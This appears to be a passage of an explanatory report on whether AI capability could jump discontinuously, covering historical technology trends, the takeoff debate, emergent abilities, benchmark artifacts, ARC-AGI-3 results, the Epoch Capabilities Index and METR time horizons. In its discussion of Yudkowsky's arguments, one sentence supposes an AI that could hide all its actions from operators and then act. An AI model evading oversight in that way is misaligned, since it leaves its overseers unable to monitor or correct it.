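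The count also depends on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It represented a jump of around 400 years of progress against a straight or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship size had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and the jump against that curve was 11 or 13 years.

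### Turning the count into a prior

On average, robust hundred-year jumps occurred in about 0.1 percent of years, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. But they were so large that they made up about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend.

The 1 percent is the natural starting estimate of the chance that AI will have such a jump in the next ten years. It may be too low, because it averages over long periods before 1800, when the researchers found few jumps. The 14 percent is a better starting estimate of the chance that AI will reach broad expert-level capability as part of a jump, since a threshold placed at random along a trend has about that chance of falling inside a jump. After allowing for how AI Impacts picked its trends, 5 to 10 percent seems reasonable before considering anything specific to AI.

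That prior is for an enormous jump, and AI improves so fast that a much smaller one would matter. According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the length of software task that AI can complete on its own has doubled about every six months since 2019. At that rate, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. A two-year jump would be a sixteenfold increase, which would be startling, but AI Impacts didn't count jumps that small. Smaller jumps must be more common than large ones, though nobody knows by how much.

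The same data suggest that jumps often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a confirmed jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

### Why someone usually builds the worse version first

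Christiano argues that large jumps are uncommon because it is easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than how to do it well, so someone will usually do it slightly badly first. If many groups are competing, they will find and use the weaker version, and the better one will replace something nearly as good. He likewise expects that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world almost as much.

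This argument holds only if people are working hard on the thing being measured and the slightly worse version is useful.

AI Impacts' data fit the first condition fairly well. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A feature is a desirable quality other than the product's main purpose, so an eccentric project can leap ahead on it. The ship *Great Eastern*, for example, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The six trends closest to a product's actual purpose contained no hundred-year jumps. But six is a very small sample, and even if a third of such trends contained a jump that large, a sample of six would include none of them about 9 percent of the time.

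Nuclear weapons fail the second condition. A bomb with slightly too little uranium can't sustain the chain reaction, so it won't work even as a slightly weaker bomb.

AI companies are spending vast sums to make their systems useful, so the first condition clearly holds for AI. So the arguments for a jump are mostly reasons to think a slightly worse version of a very capable AI wouldn't be worth much.

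### Whether AI is an exception

The best-known argument for a discrete transition compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only three or four times as large, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build power stations. If a small change in the brain made that difference, a small change in an AI system might also produce a large jump in capability.

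Christiano replies that chimpanzees are useless at science and engineering because evolution wasn't selecting for those skills, whereas AI developers select for useful work at every step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) makes the same point and adds that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of thinking as a group. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and says it has received too little engagement for such an influential argument.

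Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. So at least one fairly small change in design brings many abilities at once, and AI developers might find another. He also objects that Christiano assumes capability will grow smoothly when people do the selecting, without a worked-out account of how it grows.

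Yudkowsky is right that such a change is possible, but the comparison doesn't show when AI would reach it, or whether it already has. Training compute has grown fourfold a year since 2010, which is about the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size, yet in most of those years AI didn't improve by anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. This is weak evidence, because training compute isn't the same as brain size, but it suggests that a fourfold increase isn't enough by itself to produce such a change.

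Another argument is that intelligence might depend on a single insight that nobody has had yet. If the insight is simple, someone could find it in one step, and AI would leap forward. Something like this happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

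AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps, so intelligence would have to be unusually simple even among simple inventions to cause one. If deep learning is already the key insight, the remaining progress would come mostly from more hardware, which tends to arrive gradually. This reply depends on the group's view that jumps are extremely rare, which it formed when it had verified only about five of them. After the full count, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. That weakens the reply somewhat, but the burden of proof still falls on whoever thinks a particular insight is missing.

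Yudkowsky also argues that skills worth little separately can be worth a great deal together. A smooth increase in some quantity can then change behavior suddenly. The first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but the change was still abrupt. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its operators might do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act.

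How abrupt the change is depends on how the skills combine. In the earlier example of a thirty-step project that any single failure ruins, raising a system's success rate on each step from 90 to 95 to 99 percent raises the share of projects it finishes from about 4 to 21 to 74 percent. The rise is steep, but systems at intermediate levels are still useful, and anyone measuring success on the individual steps could predict the rise.

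People can also do the steps that AI does badly. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where computers took over navigation long before they could do the whole job. This is a good reply for most work, because a system with half the skills can be valuable alongside a person with the other half. It is less convincing where waiting for a person would waste most of the AI's advantage, for example if the AI works a hundred times as fast.

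The ease of copying software is a weaker reason to expect a jump, because copying can increase the effects of a jump in capability but doesn't create one. The argument is that once one capable AI exists, its developer can quickly run many copies and so suddenly increase the world's supply of intelligence. But every program can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because those computers already have one that is nearly as good.

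### The special case of autonomous research

Some people accept all the arguments for gradual progress and still expect one abrupt change, when AI can do AI research without human help. Until then, they think, progress depends mainly on hardware and investment, which change slowly. After that, the speed of human researchers would no longer limit progress. AI systems that think much faster than humans could find better ways to use existing hardware, and getting from there to superintelligence might take months.

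The historical base rate is a poor guide to whether progress will jump once AI can do AI research. People did the research behind all 38 of AI Impacts' trends, and technologies such as bridges and explosives did not help design their successors. Smooth progress in AI so far isn't much evidence against a jump either, because people who expect one also expect progress to be smooth until AI can do that research.

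AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. That is a reason to ask for evidence about this particular loop, especially about how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The group also notes that the loop would speed up progress without strictly producing a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. A drastic speedup could still look like a jump to everyone outside the company.

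The main disagreement is about how the loop of AI speeding up AI research starts. If AI that can do a tenth of the research already speeds it up a little, and AI that can do half speeds it up more, the acceleration will be visible well before people become unnecessary. If the remaining human tasks instead hold up the research until the last one is automated, most of the acceleration will come at the end.

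### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven of those interviewed worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

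The interviewers asked whether a clear, continuous path to automating AI research already existed or whether large obstacles remained, which one participant described as needing a "quantum leap". Of the 21 participants who clearly addressed this, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided.

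A majority of 12 to 9 is too small to show what AI researchers in general think, and the sample wasn't random. Ten participants came through personal connections and recommendations, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. The researchers used the AI model Claude to classify the transcripts for the charts of participants' positions. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

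The skeptics in these interviews doubted that AI would soon improve itself because they thought this would require a jump. In their view, AI lacked something that gradual progress wouldn't supply, such as memory, creativity or research taste. Those who expected self-improving AI within a few years tended to think current trends would be enough. So someone can expect a transition soon without expecting a jump, and evidence that progress is continuous can support the forecast that AI will soon improve itself.

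Some of the skeptics' examples are now out of date. One doctoral student didn't think the language models of 2025 could produce groundbreaking ideas. By October 2026, AI had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and had solved hundreds of other open problems. But the doubt about AI's research taste remains, because a proof can be checked, and choosing which AI experiments to run with scarce computing power is a different skill.

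### Progress that beats the forecasts

The speed of these results surprised almost everyone, but that surprise isn't necessarily a sign of a jump. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters, the public and Todd himself with what happened over the following 18 months. The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off.

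In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054.

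None of this is in itself evidence of a jump, because a jump is a departure from the past trend, and forecasts can miss without one. Todd's explanation for his own misses doesn't involve a jump. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster trend continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

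A small error in the expected growth rate compounds quickly. If someone expects a quantity to double every six months and it doubles every four, after two years it will be 64 times its starting level instead of the expected 16. The forecast is too low by a factor of four, even though growth was steady throughout.

One forecast of a benchmark can also miss while another is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a separate survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The same forecasters were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A missed forecast therefore doesn't prove a jump, because whether FrontierMath jumped would depend on whether its result was compared with Todd's prediction or the survey's.

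The misses do show a tendency to underestimate progress, which anyone setting a prior should correct for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Correcting for this means expecting faster progress, but not necessarily a higher chance of a jump. But most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that there haven't been any.

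## How to tell whether a sudden gain on one test is real

In 2022, language models seemed to acquire some abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One of the paper's examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single calculations. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

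Another example suggests that this can mislead even the people building the models. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later scored above chance with a model of similar design that used about eight times the compute.

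Gains look sudden partly because there are few models to plot. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion. The largest rise is between the last two models, which differ about thirteenfold in size, and there is no model in between to show whether accuracy rose gradually or abruptly.

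### How smooth progress produces a sudden score

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. As in the earlier example of a ten-step project that any failure ruins, if a model gets each step of a ten-step answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

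| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The same calculation shows how a smooth fall in prediction error can produce a sudden rise in scores. Prediction error is usually measured by loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token (a word or fragment of a word). So *p* equals *e*^(−loss), and the chance of getting all ten tokens right is *e*^(−10 × loss). If each new model halves the loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the share of fully correct answers is roughly 0, 0.03, 2, 14, 37 and 61 percent. Someone who saw only these percentages would think that the models made no progress for two generations.

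Schaeffer and his coauthors tested whether sudden gains were real using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the tokens needed to correct each answer, instead of the number of perfect answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. A short test can easily fail to detect such low accuracy. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

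"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice can produce a jump even when a task needs no long chain of steps, because the model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes slightly more likely than the others. There were also many chances to find a jump by luck, since BIG-Bench's tasks (at least 220), scoring rules (about 40) and model families (about 10) make some 88,000 combinations.

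This is a strong argument against taking a jump on an exact-match test at face value. But it doesn't rule out real jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Counting wrong tokens can understate how wrong an answer is. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 when the right sum is 9724 has only one token to correct, but is off by 7,000. They also note that some tasks, including translation from French to English, show a jump even with partial credit. The translation example is less convincing because the usual metric, BLEU, doesn't give partial credit smoothly. It compares sequences of one to four words with a reference translation, and as Schaeffer and colleagues explain, it can give zero if no four-word sequence matches.

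*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on whether sudden gains are real. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these were sets of exam questions, and the other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. The turning point on the exams remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option instead of whether the model chose it.

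The scores were flat at first and then climbed gradually, so a chart of score against loss shows a bend rather than a jump. Forecasters still can't tell from the flat part of the curve where the bend will come.

A sudden gain may partly reflect a model learning how to take the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Older models rose above chance at about 10²² FLOPs of training compute. After practice on 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, models rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as much. Switching to a continuous metric did not remove the jump. Scores rose more smoothly when the researchers stopped listing the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the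 question. So the smaller models could apparently identify some of the right answers but couldn't handle the multiple-choice format.

Luck in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from hundreds of small networks trained to add numbers and tested on numbers longer than any in the training data. The networks differed only in their random seed, which determines things like a network's initial weights. At many sizes they split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly hadn't. The share that succeeded rose fairly gradually with network size. If that share is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent at four sizes, a researcher who trains one network at each size could easily see two failures and then two successes, and report a threshold.

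The researchers found a similar split in scores when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture containing MMLU-style questions. One group of runs scored near zero because the model couldn't produce answers in the right format, while the other scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The split remained when they used a continuous measure. Training the largest models dozens of times is too expensive, so outsiders usually see the result of only one training run.

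*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, regardless of how the task is scored. A test that mixed many difficulties could still show steady progress, because each extra layer would let the network solve a few more questions. Large benchmarks may be closer to this mixed test. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. But pooling models trained so differently could blur some real transitions, because they would happen at different model sizes.

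A more practical reply to the metric objection is that people often need the whole answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that exact match is probably what people ultimately care about, and that counting wrong tokens tracks it poorly. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits right is useless. If a model goes from 90 to 99 percent accuracy on each digit, the share of account numbers it gets entirely right goes from 35 to 90 percent, and a bank might reasonably start using it. AI's effects would then change abruptly even though the underlying skill had not.

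### Abrupt changes inside training

Researchers have also found abrupt changes in a single network as it learns. The best-known case in language models involves induction heads. Attention heads are components that let the network use information from earlier in the text, and induction heads use it to continue patterns. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a passage, they make "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This takes two heads in different layers. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses those records to find what followed the current token last time.

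*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Before the change, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm units of loss). Afterward it was about 0.4, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on.

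The evidence that induction heads cause the sudden improvement is good for small models. Networks with a single layer can't form these heads and don't show the improvement, but they do show it after a small design change that lets the heads form. Removing the heads from trained small models also takes away much of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appear at the same time.

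This jump is real and fairly important, but no one comparing finished models would see it, because it happens in the first 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training. Afterward, the 0.4 nats figure stays about the same throughout training and across many model sizes. The jump therefore can't explain any leap from a 2025 model to a 2026 one, since both made it early in training.

Sudden gains are even more dramatic in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them (Power, Burda and colleagues, *Grokking*, 2022). In the standard setup, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces, a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97, so 60 plus 50 is 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and the network trains on half of them. It soon gets that half right while doing badly on the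 rest. After much more training on the same half, it starts getting the rest right too.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, call this the field's "fruit fly" experiment. It is convenient partly because it is small. Large language models usually learn under different conditions. Du and colleagues note that these models tend to underfit their training text overall, whereas grokking happens after a network has fitted its examples too closely. Large models may still fit some patterns early, such as addition, so something like grokking could occur in parts of them.

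Small language models may also change abruptly during training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length, variety and correctness of the words it produced, and found a point at which it went from fragments to coherent words. The loss curve showed nothing unusual at that point.

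Hong and Hong take this as evidence of a real reorganization because several statistics changed together. But all of those statistics came from the same generated words, and a word is correct only if every letter is. Steady improvement on letters would therefore make correct words appear rather suddenly, for the same reason as in the table above. The result is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if someone identified what changed inside the network.

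Even if a large model goes through thousands of such changes, its broad capability may not jump. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to Michaud and colleagues the hypothesis that language modeling consists of many discrete subtasks that networks learn one by one. Suppose a broad test depends equally on 1,000 of these subtasks. A network might learn each one suddenly, but each would add only 0.1 percentage points to the score. If the network learns them at different times, the score will rise smoothly.

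The total would jump only if many skills appeared together, probably because they all depend on the same missing part. Induction heads come close, since their formation is visible in the average loss over all kinds of text. The shared turning point at a loss of 2.2 might be another case, although the four tests covered only two kinds of task. Professional work could also have a shared requirement, such as keeping track of a long project, so a common cause is worth looking for when scores on several unrelated tests jump at once.

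### A checklist for a sudden score

A jump on one test can come from at least five things other than a leap in general ability.

| What changed | How it can produce a jump | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Only perfect answers earn credit | Score partial answers, and use enough questions to distinguish a low score from zero |
| Prompt | Examples or instructions help the new model more | Try several prompts, and use the same ones for every model |
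| Tools and software | The new model has better memory, search or code tools | Run the old and new models in the same software |
| Leaked questions | The new model saw the answers in training | Use questions that nobody has published |
| Training method | The developer trained the new model on similar tasks | Give every model the same practice, or change the format |

Prompts mattered a lot in the early claims of sudden gains. Wei and colleagues found that asking models to write out their reasoning helped on math word problems only above roughly 100 billion parameters, so the same change to a prompt could raise one model's score and leave another's flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a claimed jump should also hold across different subsets of the questions, and that the evidence is stronger still if researchers can find the mechanism behind it. Subsets matter because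 opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out, keeping the total score flat until both start to rise.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) guards against leaks by reporting the best scores only on puzzle sets that ARC Prize hasn't made public. Keeping questions private doesn't rule out gains from practice on similar tasks, which is legitimate and probably more common than leaks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same pretraining compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Both leads disappeared after all the models were given the same practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends such practice before every comparison. Outsiders often can't do this with the strongest models, because the companies that own them don't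 allow further training.

A gain from a new training method may still be genuine. If a company trains a model on thousands of spreadsheets and it gets much better at spreadsheets, that improvement is useful to accountants, but the model hasn't necessarily improved at everything else.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on both finishing and using few actions. Around June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score of any AI model, 1.5 percent, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 99.9 percent.

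On the day of the release, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the higher score came from software adapted to OpenAI's models and the lower one from the benchmark's standard software. With the standard software, only the notes Astra writes carry over from one request to the next. The adapted software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort.

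| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the standard software to the adapted one adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the standard software but hardly any with the adapted one, so a low standard score seems to reflect poor note-taking at least as much as an inability to work out the games.

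Which number to use depends on the comparison. The adapted version is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago. On 96 percent of levels in that version, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize prefers the standard version for comparing companies' models, because it is the same for everyone.

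To measure progress between two models, both have to be tested with the same version of the software. MindStudio, a software company, says that an earlier OpenAI model scored about 7.8 percent with the standard software and about 38 percent with an adapted version that let it keep its reasoning. If those figures are right, Astra gained about 55 points with the standard software and 62 with the adapted version. Comparing the earlier model's standard score with Astra's adapted score gives 92 points, which overstates the gain, but most of it remains when both models use the same version.

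The other items on the checklist leave more doubt. The scores come from a semi-private set of games, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain them, but OpenAI could still have trained Astra on similar games. The metric may also exaggerate how sudden the progress was. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, rather than solving games inefficiently at first, as ARC Prize had expected. A small improvement in working out rules could therefore turn many near-zero scores into high ones.

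ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The progress wasn't confined to games, since OpenAI reported a near-perfect score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in the same announcement.

It is harder to say whether this was a jump above the previous trend, because scores near zero tell us so little about it. Suppose that solving a game takes ten separate insights. A rise from 1.5 to 62.7 percent would then mean that the chance of getting each insight rose from about 66 to 95 percent, which would still be very fast for three months. But a model with a 50 percent chance of getting each insight would have scored 0.1 percent, and one with a 60 percent chance would have scored 0.6 percent, so several earlier generations could have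 improved steadily while their scores all stayed near zero.

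## How to put different models on one capability scale

A benchmark can't show progress when scores are near zero, as they were in the early results on ARC-AGI-3, or near 100 percent. AI improves so fast that models' scores stay between these extremes only briefly. According to Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, benchmarks tend to saturate, or reach the top of their range, within one to three years. In its data on three sets of mathematics problems, each set covers only a small part of recent progress.

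| Model | Released | GSM8K (school word problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Someone who had only the competition problems would see almost no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and then a leap to o3.

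The two main ways around this are to combine many benchmarks into a single scale and to measure tasks by how long they take people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, *α*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models pass its level of difficulty. The expected score is

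score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve called a logistic. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, a much weaker model close to zero, and a much stronger one close to 100. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. The same ECI gain therefore looks much more abrupt on ARC-AGI.

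Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two benchmarks can be compared through the models that have scores on both.

For example, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model takes only the easy test and scores 27 percent, which puts its capability 10 points below the test's difficulty. A middling model takes both tests. It scores 88 percent on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, and 27 percent on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that one. The hard test must therefore be 30 points harder than the easy test. If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, it is 10 points above that test and 50 points above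 the old model, even though the two models have no test in common.

Because the slopes aren't known in advance, Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores outside that range carry little information. The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them.

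The formula can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper used a different scale, on which GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.65. Because the starting point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a third model at 140 would be halfway between them if the formula is right.

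When each model gets a single capability number, the fitted values explain an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But a single number doesn't capture specialization. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

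The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a leap in hacking skill alone might barely change a model's score.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's capability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of human expert time, that the AI completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

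METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and an automatic check decides whether each attempt passes. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

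Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same formula as the ECI's, except that human time takes the place of estimated difficulty. Solving it for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50 percent horizon of any model METR had tested, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes. Together, the two horizons determine the whole curve and give a *β* of roughly 0.6.

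| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The headline figure and the 95 percent figure differ by a factor of about 140, although both describe the same model on the same tasks. An employer who could accept only one failure in twenty would care about the 95 percent figure, which is 5 minutes.

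The lower rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks. METR showed how sensitive the curve is by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent later. With the altered results, the 80 percent horizon rose to over 2 hours, which would put the 95 percent horizon above 20 minutes instead of at 5.

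A 12-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. When it succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. The success rate is an average across tasks, so the AI may do much better or worse on a particular one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so the hours reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, not someone who knows the code.

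### How reliable the hours are

Few of the long tasks have measured human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that 31 of the 228 tasks behind the Opus 4.6 figure take people eight hours or more. METR had measured times for only five of these and used estimates for the other 26. Its analysis suggests that about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 8 or 30.

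These errors don't simply cancel out. The tasks with the longest time estimates probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated them, which makes the strongest models' time horizons look longer than they are.

Other reasonable choices also lower the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
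| Fit a different curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in task length | About 7.6 hours, very uncertain |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |

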